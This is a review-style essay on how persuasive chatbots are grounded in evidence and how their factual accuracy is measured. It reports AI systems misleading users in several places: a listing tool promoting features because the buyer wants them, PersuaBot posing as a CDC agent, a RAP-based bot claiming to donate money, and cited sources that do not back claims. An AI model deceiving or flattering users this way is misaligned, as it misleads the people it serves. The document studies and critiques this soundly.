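Writing a property listing for a particular buyer involves selecting facts, as a persuasive turn in a dialogue does. *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from recorded attributes of a property, such as its size and number of bathrooms. A small neural network uses these to predict unrecorded selling points, such as bright rooms, and gives each a value *s* between 0 and 1. The system normally keeps selling points with a value of at least 0.5.

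It then takes account of what the buyer wants. Each buyer rates how much different features matter, and the system also admits a selling point if

s + c·(r − r₀) ≥ 0.5

where *r* is the buyer's rating, *r₀* is a neutral rating and *c* sets how much preferences count. Suppose that the network gives brightness a value of 0.4, so the flat is probably not bright. If *c* is 0.1 and the neutral rating is 3, a buyer who rates brightness at 5 adds 0.2 to the value. The total is 0.6, and brightness becomes a selling point because she wants it. InterCRS had slipped into telling users what they hoped to hear, and this formula can have the same effect by design.

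In the last stage, the system retrieves the ten listings with the most similar features and compares them with the property to find anything unusual about it. This let it say that one flat's built-in storage was rare among similarly priced homes, which a participant gave as her reason for preferring that description. The comparison is real information that a buyer would struggle to collect herself, but it has to make sense to her. Another participant read that a flat was in the top 2% in Chicago for amenities and called the claim "nonsense".

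About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of descriptions without knowing who or what wrote them. Wu and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict more wins for the higher-rated side as the gap grows. AI Realtor reached 1318 and professional realtors 947. The realtors had not known what each buyer wanted, but a version of AI Realtor without that information still reached 1151. The researchers also report a 70% win rate for AI Realtor over the professionals, although the rating gap implies about 89%.

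In a check against the recorded attributes, AI Realtor was more accurate than human realtors on exact details such as the number of bathrooms. The realtors lost marks partly for rounding up, as in "nearly 2,000 ( 1,828) sqft". But the check left out some of the most persuasive claims, as happened with PersuaBot's closing appeals. Nobody checked whether the rooms that AI Realtor advertised as bright were bright, and the network that predicts selling points was right about 69% of the time on test data.

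### Opening the corpus to the web

All of these systems search text that somebody chose in advance, so they can't find evidence about events that happened after the text was chosen. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested language-model persuaders in the days after two events that happened after the models' training data ended: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

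For each event, the researchers wrote a fact sheet from news reports and put it in the model's instructions. The sheet separated confirmed facts from rumours that investigators had disproved, and marked open questions, such as the gunman's motive. In the Trump experiment, the sheet was the model's only source of evidence. In the Kirk experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could also search the web, but only to verify facts.

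This experiment used the live web more narrowly than PersuaBot does. The researchers chose the main evidence, and the model used the web to check it. Among 1,042 people who believed a conspiracy theory about Kirk's death, those who talked to the model ended up 7.5 points less confident in it, on a 100-point scale, than those who had chatted about cats and dogs, and 6.5 points less confident than those who had read a list of 15 facts with sources. The experiment did not compare the model with and without web access, so it does not show how much the search contributed.

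In 34 conversations, the model told people that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions stated that he had been and it had web access to news sites that would have confirmed this. Costello and colleagues do not explain the error, but the model's training data predated Kirk's death, and old training can evidently override supplied text. Giving a model a search tool therefore does not guarantee that it will search when it needs to, or that its reply will match what it finds.

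Searching the open web also makes a system more likely to accept a false claim, because a model that searches long enough can find a page to support almost any claim. A small corpus can cause the opposite error, as when PersuaBot rejected a true statement about Literacy Boost. The builder of a closed corpus can remove wrong or outdated material in advance, but a system that searches the live web has to judge each page as it retrieves it. It also has to save a copy of the page so that people can check the claim later.

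The web contains information that a charity's website leaves out, such as critical news reports and independent evaluations, but whether it reaches the conversation depends on what the model searches for. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) describes debating agents that can search the web mid-argument. Under their prompt, they must not state facts from memory and must admit when the evidence is insufficient. Each agent also has an assigned worldview and preferred types of evidence, and must make an argument that fits the worldview. This gives it a reason to favor evidence from one side, even though it can search the whole web.

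### Choices for a builder

The best corpus depends on which claims the system needs to support. Fundraisers will want facts about whether a charity's help made a difference, and independent evaluations would be a better source for these than the charity's own website. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and it raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. PersuaBot could cite outside judgements only if the charity's own pages mentioned them, which is presumably how it found the four-star Charity Navigator rating that it cited to a sceptical simulated user.

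The evidence a system finds depends on the query as much as on the corpus. WikiChat's first query follows the user's interest, while PersuaBot writes many of its queries to suit an appeal the model has already made. A builder can also make the search favor the persuader's side. The system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) searches a collection of arguments with political scores and selects them by political alignment as well as similarity of meaning. A relevant argument with the wrong alignment may therefore never reach the model that writes the reply. PC-CRS partly avoids this problem by looking up a film's whole record instead of searching for praise, though the model can still leave out the bad reviews.

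When a search finds no evidence, the system needs a way to respond without inventing any. WikiChat uses a stock reply, "Sorry, I'm not sure", which the model rewords to suit the conversation. PersuaBot says something similar when it cannot answer a question, but it leaves out any appeal of its own that it cannot support. The developers get a report, while the user hears a different argument and doesn't know that the search for the first one failed. This is often harmless, but it matters more when the missing evidence is about something central, such as whether the charity's programs work.

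A model can admit that it knows little and still persuade people. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model in Costello and colleagues' first experiment relied less on facts and argument than models had when discussing older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were unclear and asked people what evidence would change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by about 7 points compared with the cats-and-dogs group.

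Social content is the hardest part to control because it often shares a sentence with a factual claim. For example, PersuaBot told one reluctant simulated user, "I can assure you that Save the Children is a highly reputable organization", which both offers comfort and makes a claim. Splitting a draft by strategy does not separate the two, and the researchers found that reassurance was among the most common purposes in PersuaBot's charity conversations. It would be safer to look for claims in every sentence, whatever its label, and skip fact-checking only for sentences that contain none.

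Some of the claims are about the chatbot itself. In the health task, PersuaBot told a simulated user who distrusted doctors that it was speaking "as a CDC agent". It was actually a research prototype whose instructions were to play that role, and searching the CDC's website would not have corrected the claim. A builder could add a short list of facts about the system to the corpus, including who runs it and that it has no money, job or children. The friendly parts of each reply could then be checked against that list too.

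## How is grounding measured?

Researchers usually sum up how well a chatbot keeps to its evidence in one number, the support rate:

support rate = supported claims / all claims made

To measure grounding, researchers split the chatbot's replies into claims, look for evidence on each claim, and label the claim according to what the evidence shows. Most fact-checkers built on language models work this way and label each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026).

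### Splitting and labelling

Two studies can report different support rates for the same text if they divide it into claims differently. PersuaBot's sentence about the two sisters in Yemen contains at least six claims: Maha is 10, Maya is 16, they are sisters, a landmine injured them, they were collecting firewood, and it happened in Yemen. If only Maya's age were wrong, a checker that treated the sentence as a single claim would score it 0 out of 1, while a checker that split it into these six would score it 5 out of 6.

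A claim also has to make sense on its own. "85% of all expenditures went to program services" could match evidence from the wrong year if the splitting step drops "in fiscal year 2021". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a sensible test, which treats missing context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which compares methods for checking scientific claims, uses a typical prompt for the labelling step. The model receives a claim and five retrieved sentences, and must judge the claim using only those sentences. It answers "Support" or "Contradict" if the evidence clearly does either, and "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise. It must also pay attention to numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately".

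Models can take such instructions too literally. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 marked any claim with a rounded number as false until the researchers told it to allow small differences. By that standard, a fundraiser's claim about "about 106 million children" would be marked false if the source gave 105.9 million.

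### What "Fact-Checked" means for PersuaBot

Furumai and colleagues had three crowdworkers read at least three passages from the corpus for each of PersuaBot's claims and label the claim "Fact-Checked", "Incorrect" or "Not Enough Information". The researchers then checked every claim labelled "Not Enough Information" against the whole corpus, in case the search had missed the relevant passage. These claims already counted as failures, so the second check could only raise a chatbot's score.

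Since the corpus was the charity's own website, "Fact-Checked" means that the website backs the claim. GPT-3.5 on its own could not read the website. If it correctly recalled a fact from a newspaper but the website did not mention that fact, the claim would be labelled "Not Enough Information" and lower its score just as a made-up claim would. The percentage therefore favours any system that writes from the corpus. Reporting all three labels separately would at least show how many of the failures contradicted the corpus.

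The sample of claims was also fairly small. The conversations with 160 people produced 465 claims across four chatbots, or about 116 per chatbot. At that size, PersuaBot's score of 94.3% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, and probably more, because claims from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

### Older measures of attribution

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that judges a sentence only by what a given source says. Raters first decide whether they can understand the sentence in its context. If they can, they decide whether it would be right to say "According to this source", followed by the sentence. A sentence that passes is called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. The test deliberately does not check whether the source is right.

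Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of judgement into a percentage in *FActScore*. They split short biographies written by language models into claims of one fact each, then calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. FActScore gives every claim the same weight and ignores what a biography leaves out, so a biography that correctly states a person's birthplace and nothing else scores 100%. Most later support rates share both features.

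### How often do automatic checkers get it wrong?

Checking by hand is slow, so most researchers now leave it to models. The main public comparison of these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each with a source document and a human label. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report how their own product and its rivals stood in November 2026. The ranking uses balanced accuracy:

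balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In one of the datasets, a set of news article summaries, the source supports 501 of the 558 claims, so a checker that accepted every claim would be right 90% of the time without catching any errors. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

The two best checkers, GauntletScore and Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, both score about 79.5%. GauntletScore has two or three models check each claim and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. It accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, accepts 89.1% but catches 66.6%. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they have published its verdict on every claim, so others can recalculate the score.

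These errors distort any support rate that depends on such a checker. If *s* is the true support rate, *a* the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that it catches, then:

measured support rate = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·(1 − *u*)

Suppose that 94% of one chatbot's claims have support, and 80% of another's. With GauntletScore's average rates, the first chatbot would score 0.94 × 0.819 + 0.06 × 0.228, or about 78%, and the second would score about 70%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 8, and neither score is comparable with one from human raters.

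A researcher who knew *a* and *u* could calculate *s*, but both vary widely with the material. On the news summaries, GauntletScore accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 58% of unsupported ones. On answers to experts' questions, both rates are only about 60%. None of the eleven datasets consists of persuasive conversations, so anyone measuring a fundraising chatbot's grounding would first need to have people label a sample of its claims.

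People don't need to check every claim, though. Two of GauntletScore's models both labelled 5,911 of the claims as supported with high confidence, and 98.7% of these labels were correct. A designer could accept such claims automatically and have people check the rest, which made up four-fifths of the total in this test.

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a harder kind of claim to check, where the evidence is spread over large databases. More than half of the 30 models tested were right less than 55% of the time, and the models also struggled to recognise when there was no evidence to decide a claim. A claim about how a charity spends its money may depend on data like this rather than on a sentence that a search can find.

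Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six models they tested were less accurate at checking claims that answered the question directly than at checking supplementary ones. If this holds for charity conversations, a checker would be more reliable on how many countries the charity works in than on whether donations get misused. An overall support rate hides this difference because it counts both kinds of claim equally.

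The human labels can be wrong too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note that most checkers were built for short factual claims and had not been tested on long research reports. In their benchmark, a checker can challenge a label by submitting evidence, and an auditor then decides whether to change the label.

Another group of benchmarks tests the models that write text rather than those that check it. The company Vectara gives models a document to summarise and measures how often they add something the document does not support. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Vectara also relies on an automatic checker, which may have wrongly counted some of these errors.

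### Checking claims on the web

A checker can also search the web for each claim. This tests whether the claim is accurate, whatever the chatbot based it on, and it works for chatbots that have no corpus. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 466,769 claims from political conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) adopted it to study whether people resist a chatbot more when they know its aim.

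In the later study, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was told to persuade with facts and evidence. Afterwards, an older model, GPT-4o, listed every checkable claim in the chatbot's 6,324 messages. It found 12,681, or 2.01 per message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

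| Score | Share of claims | Counted as accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 70.0% | Yes |
| 51 to 89 | 25.7% | Yes |
| Exactly 50 | 2.2% (284 claims) | No |
| 21 to 49 | 0.1% (12 claims) | No |
| 0 to 20 | 2.0% (249 claims) | No |

95.7% of the claims passed, but this figure depends heavily on the threshold. If a score of exactly 50 had been enough, 97.9% would have passed. If claims had needed at least 90, only 70.0% would have. The claims that scored exactly 50 are probably mostly ones that the search could not settle. If so, the pipeline does not distinguish claims that lack evidence from false ones, and neither does PersuaBot's percentage.

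The percentage is also a poor guide to what any one person heard. Of the 1,448 conversations that contained at least one claim, 367 had at least one that failed, so about one person in four heard a failed claim. This is to be expected, because a typical conversation contained seven claims. If each has a 95.7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.957⁷, or about 26%.

Claim density, the number of claims per message or conversation, therefore needs to appear alongside the support rate. The chatbots in the earlier study made only about 0.70 claims per message, and 81% of their claims passed. From the earlier study to the later one, the failure rate fell from 19% to about 4%, but failed claims per message fell only from roughly 0.13 to 0.09.

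To check how reliable the scoring model was, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages and rate their accuracy. They then compared the fact-checkers' averages with the model's results. The correlations were 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

These are good results, but a correlation mainly shows whether the model and the fact-checkers ranked the messages similarly. If the model scored every message 20 points too high, the correlation would be the same, but many more claims would pass the threshold of 50. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate. Telling these apart is easier than finding the few bad claims among thousands that mostly score 90 or more.

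All 198 validation messages came from a single version of GPT-4o. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr relied on this validation when checking a newer chatbot, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. They ran their checks more than a year later, when the web had changed.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. The study tested 15 models, including the search model from these two studies, on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online.

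When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the models' F1 scores, averaged over the six ratings, rose by a mean of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. Rating claims on a six-point scale is also harder than deciding whether they score above 50. The study mainly shows that giving a model web search does not make it a reliable judge of disputed political claims.

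### Borrowed citations, invented lives and opinions

A support check compares a finished claim with a passage, so it cannot show whether the model used the passage. Because PersuaBot searches after drafting, a claim that matches the charity's website passes even if the model guessed it. This does little harm when the corpus is reliable, but on the open web a chatbot could link to any page that agrees with it. One way to detect such citations would be to change a figure in the retrieved passage and run the model again. If the figure in the reply stays the same, the model was not relying on the passage.

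Invented personal experience, such as "I donate $1 to Save the Children every month", needs a different check. Furumai and colleagues asked people for a separate rating, from 1 to 5, of how honest each chatbot was about being an AI. Real users gave PersuaBot 3.8 and RAP, whose plan includes an offer to donate, 3.2. One user complained that RAP claimed to donate regularly, "so trying to make itself seem human".

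The rating is useful but imprecise. In some simulated conversations, raters marked PersuaBot down for remarks like "Japan is known for its delicious cuisine", which the researchers think the raters took for personal opinions. A chatbot can make that remark without pretending to have eaten the food. Counting the sentences in which a chatbot claims to have money, a body or a past would measure this kind of dishonesty more directly.

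Opinions usually go unchecked, as they do in PersuaBot. GauntletScore is slightly better in normal use, because its reports list the statements it leaves unscored as opinions or forecasts. These may be the statements that matter most in a persuasive chatbot. For example, "Your donation can make a significant impact" is partly a forecast, and it is the user's main reason to donate. A support rate of 95% means less if half the reply consists of such sentences, so researchers should report how much text they excluded from the calculation.

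### Finding what a true claim leaves out

Human fact-checkers have long had a category for claims that mislead by omission. PolitiFact's "Half True" applies to statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. *Half-truths fill the air* (Adair, 2012) reported that 32% of PolitiFact's national ratings of campaign ads were "Half True", compared with 22% of its national ratings overall. The two lowest ratings, "False" and "Pants on Fire", were less common for ads (18%) than overall (29%). PolitiFact chooses which claims to check, so these are not the rates for all political speech, but they suggest that professional persuaders rely more on selective use of facts than on plain falsehood.

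Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER to find half-truths, which they define as accurate claims that leave out evidence that would make their implied conclusion much less plausible. In their example, a politician says unemployment is at its lowest in half a century, so the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and the statistics no longer counted many people who had given up looking for work.

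TRACER first sorts the available evidence into what the claim mentions and what it omits. It then writes down the conclusion the claim invites and the assumptions that conclusion depends on. For each assumption, it uses a language model to check whether the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were false. If it would not, TRACER searches the omitted evidence for anything relevant to that assumption.

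The same steps would work for the 85% figure PersuaBot gave the participant who worried about misuse. The figure implies that her money would be safe, which assumes that program spending reaches children. A checker would then look for evidence on whether it does, instead of confirming the figure again.

The researchers added TRACER to two existing fact-checking methods and tested them on 2,000 political claims, 406 of which they classed as half-truths. One method found 37.9% of the half-truths on its own and 66.8% with TRACER. The other improved from 63.8% to 79.3%. Only about half of the claims that the combined systems labelled as half-truths actually were half-truths. TRACER had an unusual advantage, because its evidence came from PolitiFact's article on each claim, where a journalist had already tracked down the missing facts.

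Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, made the task more realistic by having their system, RADAR, search a collection of 41,952 documents. Three copies of a language model then discuss the 20 passages RADAR retrieves. The "Politician" makes the best case for the claim, the "Scientist" looks for what is missing, and the "Judge" gives the verdict.

With the small model GPT-4o mini, RADAR reached an F1 score of 56.5 out of 100 on half-truths, compared with 34.1 and 39.7 for two rival methods. Giving it all the relevant evidence raised the score only to 61.1, so most of its mistakes did not come from a failed search. On AVeriTeC, a second collection of claims, its F1 score on half-truths was only 23.8, although it judged 74% of all the claims correctly. Stronger models might do better, but a designer could not yet rely on such a system alone to approve a chatbot's replies.

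In *RCMN* (2026), models could often infer from a message and its context what the sender intended and how readers would interpret it, but they were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled readers when that depended on omitted information. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a detector that writes out the missing fact. This could be more useful than a label, because a chatbot could add the fact to its reply.

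### One reply, four scores

Different measures can give very different results for the same exchange. Suppose a charity drills wells in villages and has a chatbot that retrieves evidence only from the charity's website. A donor asks whether the wells last. The chatbot calls this a sensible question and says that the charity works in 12 countries and that 97% of its wells gave clean water when engineers inspected them. It then adds, "I give $5 a month myself."

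| Score | What the checker compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support by the corpus | The two claims about the charity with the charity's website | 2 out of 2: the website gives both figures |
| Truth on the open web | The same two claims with news reports and public records | 1 out of 2: the charity has since left two of the countries |
| Honesty about being an AI | What the chatbot says about itself with the facts about the system | Fail: it has no money to give |
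| Completeness | The answer that the reply implies with all the relevant evidence | Fail: a survey found only 55% of the wells working after three years |

The second and third problems are easy to fix. The charity can update its website to say ten countries, and the chatbot can drop the sentence about giving. The reply then passes the first three checks, but it still leads the donor to believe that nearly all the wells last. The engineers inspected each well in the week it opened, so the 97% is accurate but does not answer her question.

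To catch this omission, a checker has to detect that the reply implies an answer about how long wells last, and then look for evidence on that point. If it searches only the charity's website, it will find nothing and pass the reply. If it searches the web, it may find the survey, but it still has to judge which omissions matter. For example, the reply also left out how many people the charity employs, which makes no difference to a donor asking about broken wells.

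Completeness is also hard to express as a percentage, since nobody can count everything a reply might have mentioned. Instead, raters could see the evidence on both sides and judge whether the reply omits anything that would change the answer to the donor's question. In this example, they would probably want the reply to include one more sentence giving the survey's result. But the charity's website does not mention the survey, so a checker that used only that website would label the new sentence "Not Enough Information", and the support rate would fall from 100% to 67%.

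## Does retrieval reduce made-up claims?

Retrieval usually reduces the share of claims that a chatbot makes up, often by half or more. But most of the evidence comes from chatbots built to inform people, and in a few tests a persuasive chatbot with retrieval did worse than the same model without it.

### Chatbots built to inform

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) trained BART, the language model that RAP also used, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person could consult Wikipedia. Some versions of the chatbot searched Wikipedia before replying. Researchers from the same lab judged samples of 100 replies on topics that did not appear in the training conversations.

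Without retrieval, 68.2% of the replies contained something false. With retrieval, between 7.9% and 21.5% did, depending on how the model combined the passages. In a conversation about Elvis Presley, BART without retrieval named "Love Me Do" as its favourite of his songs and dated it to 1999, although it is a Beatles song from 1962. A version with retrieval named "Heartbreak Hotel" and the right year. It also wrote that it really liked the song, which no passage from Wikipedia could support.

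Retrieving more text sometimes increased errors. When the researchers raised the number of documents from 5 to 25, the share of replies with an error rose from 7.9% to 19.8% in the most accurate version and from 17.0% to 21.5% in another.

Even a model that has the right passage may not stick to it. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the problem to the training data. Two linguists compared 200 human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia with the passages the writers had in front of them, and found that 62% of the replies contained something the passage did not support.

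The 62% figure includes replies that were not false. Dziri and colleagues counted any opinion, feeling or personal experience as a hallucination, along with true facts that were missing from the passage. About half of the hallucinations were these personal remarks, which people make naturally in conversation. A model trained on these replies learns to make similar remarks, even though it has no personal experiences.

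Most of the models tested departed from the passage more often than people had. GPT-2, an early language model, did so in 81.2% of its replies. A model called CTRL, trained to stay close to the passage, did so in only 36.0%. But another 42% of CTRL's replies did not fit the conversation, often because it had copied large parts of the passage. A fundraising system that copied from a charity's website in this way would stay close to its source but probably not be very persuasive.

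### Newer models with a search tool

Search also helps much stronger models, but many errors remain. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with models from late 2025 and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. Averaged over law, research, medicine and code, web search reduced the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where its rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

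Search was better at finding real sources than at making the models report them correctly. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source did not support the content of 51.6% of the model's claims, down from 73.8% without it. If the person being persuaded clicked on such a citation, they would find a real paper and might well trust the claim without reading the paper.

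These models have since had several successors, and the questions were deliberately hard. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family's error rate on well-documented topics can be as low as about 1%, even without search. Retrieval therefore has much less to correct on those topics. When the researchers asked about obscure but real artworks and research papers, the models tended to guess. They more often answered that they didn't know when asked about invented ones. The results of a small charity's projects are obscure but real, so a fundraising chatbot needs retrieval more than one that discusses the French Revolution.

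### PersuaBot and its rivals

In a persuasive conversation, the model is instructed to make a strong case as well as an accurate one. Furumai and colleagues tested how retrieval works in this setting by comparing PersuaBot with three other systems: WikiChat, which deletes unsupported claims without looking for replacements; the underlying language model with no retrieval; and a RAP-based system, which could only do the charity task. They ran the comparison once with GPT-3.5 as the underlying model and once with Llama 3.

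A language model played the users. For each task, it took on 20 "soft" personalities, who were open to persuasion, and 20 "tough" ones, such as unfriendly or sceptical people. This produced 400 conversations for each underlying model, containing 3,538 claims with GPT-3.5 and 1,985 with Llama 3. Crowdworkers checked the claims against the official websites that served as the corpus. The table gives the percentage that passed:

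| Task | Users | Underlying model | PersuaBot | WikiChat | No retrieval | RAP-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Soft | GPT-3.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| Charity | Soft | Llama 3 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| Charity | Tough | GPT-3.5 | 91.0 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Charity | Tough | Llama 3 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| Travel | Soft | GPT-3.5 | 97.2 | 87.7 | 83.3 | – |
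| Travel | Soft | Llama 3 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 87.9 | – |
| Travel | Tough | GPT-3.5 | 96.6 | 83.9 | 84.9 | – |
| Travel | Tough | Llama 3 | 90.0 | 66.8 | 80.5 | – |
| Health | Soft | GPT-3.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Health | Soft | Llama 3 | 97.5 | 93.5 | 89.8 | – |
| Health | Tough | GPT-3.5 | 96.6 | 92.1 | 81.9 | – |
| Health | Tough | Llama 3 | 95.9 | 76.7 | 85.1 | – |

PersuaBot had a higher support rate than the model without retrieval in all twelve rows, averaging 94.9% against 81.6%. Some of that gap comes from the measure, which penalises a true claim if the corpus doesn't contain it. But WikiChat had the same corpus as PersuaBot and averaged only 87.6%.

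With Llama 3, WikiChat had a slightly higher percentage than PersuaBot with tough users on the charity task (96.7% against 94.8%) and with soft users on the travel task (90.9% against 90.0%). This contradicts Furumai and colleagues' statement that PersuaBot had the highest percentage in every experiment. Each Llama 3 percentage is based on only about 100 claims on average, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

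They also report that chatbots tended to be less accurate with tough users, and suggest this is partly because the chatbots try to present facts that match what the users care about. The support rate was lower with tough users in 13 of the 20 comparisons. But all four chatbots did better with tough users when they ran on Llama 3 and asked for donations, so the tendency is not reliable.

Crowdworkers also read the conversations and rated their persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Averaged over the twelve rows, PersuaBot and the model without retrieval both scored 3.9, while WikiChat scored 3.2. PersuaBot therefore replaced many unsupported claims without raising or lowering rated persuasiveness. The instructions said a persuasive reply should "aim to change the user's thoughts or beliefs", so the scores may partly reflect how hard a chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade.

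### How retrieval can backfire

WikiChat did worse than Llama 3 alone in two of the six Llama 3 rows, both with tough users. Its support rate was 66.8% on the travel task, compared with 80.5% without retrieval, and 76.7% on the health task, compared with 85.1%. Over all six rows, WikiChat averaged 84.9% and Llama 3 alone 84.2%, so retrieval brought almost no benefit on average. WikiChat had reached about 98% accuracy as an informative chatbot, though with a different corpus and model.

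Furumai and colleagues attribute the failure to what happens after WikiChat deletes a claim. Suppose a user has no interest in travel and raises an objection that the tourism board's website does not address. The search finds little, and WikiChat removes whatever the model made up in its draft. But the model must still write a reply, and it is still instructed to persuade the user to visit Japan. It fills the gap with new claims, which reach the user unchecked because WikiChat has already done its fact-checking. PersuaBot is less prone to this because it either supplies facts for the model's intended appeal or drops the appeal.

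The charity results suggest that a model that lacks evidence can also keep to the facts it has, even when they do not answer the user. WikiChat seems to have done this with Llama 3 and tough users. Its support rate of 96.7% was the best of any chatbot on that task, but it scored only 2.2 for persuasiveness and 2.0 for relevance. A chatbot can therefore reach a high support rate by doing little to persuade the user.

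The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also observed that Llama 3 gives less informative replies than GPT-3.5, so it has fewer chances to make mistakes. Retrieved passages might have led Llama 3 to write in more detail and so make more mistakes, whether or not it was trying to persuade. Researchers could test this by giving WikiChat the same users and corpus but telling it only to inform them. If its support rate recovered, the instruction to persuade would be the likely cause.

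Chance may also have contributed to these gaps. If each percentage is based on about 100 claims, the travel gap is a little over twice its standard error (the typical size of a difference that arises by chance), and the health gap is about one and a half times its standard error. Claims in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, which makes both gaps even less certain.

### What 160 people thought

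Furumai and colleagues then had 160 crowdworkers talk to a chatbot about Save the Children, 40 for each system, all running on GPT-3.5. The participants were playing a role and knew that they would be rating the chatbot afterwards. The ± figures show how much the persuasiveness ratings varied:

| System | Support rate | Persuasive | Relevant | Natural | Honest about being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
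| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| WikiChat | 88.8% | 3.1 ± 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| RAP-based | 79.9% | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 76.1% | 3.5 ± 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

PersuaBot comes first on both accuracy and persuasiveness, but some of its leads are firmer than others. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a *t* value shows how large the difference between two average ratings is compared with what chance would typically produce:

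*t* = (*m₁* − *m₂*) / √(*s₁*²/*n* + *s₂*²/*n*)

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the two averages, *s₁* and *s₂* the standard deviations, and *n* the number of people per system. Comparing PersuaBot with GPT-3.5 alone gives 0.4 / √((0.7² + 1.2²)/40), or about 1.8. Researchers usually want a value of at least 2 before they rule out chance. PersuaBot's leads over WikiChat and the RAP-based system are more convincing, at about 3.1 and 2.9.

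The most important comparison for retrieval is with GPT-3.5 alone, since PersuaBot is the same model with searching and checking added. The true difference in persuasiveness could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.8 points, and the two scored the same in simulated conversations. Together, these results are weak evidence that PersuaBot's method makes a chatbot more persuasive.

The evidence on accuracy is stronger. PersuaBot's support rate was 18 points higher than that of GPT-3.5 alone, about four times the standard error. Its 5.5-point lead over WikiChat is only about one and a half times the standard error, so a larger study might not find that replacing claims improves accuracy more than deleting them.

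Nobody measured donations. The participant who feared that donations get misused said they intended to give after several more questions, but the PersuasionForGood conversations showed that such intentions do not reliably predict donations.

The ratings also cannot show how people react once they learn a claim is invented, because participants assumed that all the chatbots were factual. GPT-3.5 on its own made up or failed to support nearly a quarter of its claims, but it was rated more persuasive on average than WikiChat, which supported 89% of its claims. User ratings alone would therefore give no reason to choose the more accurate of the two.

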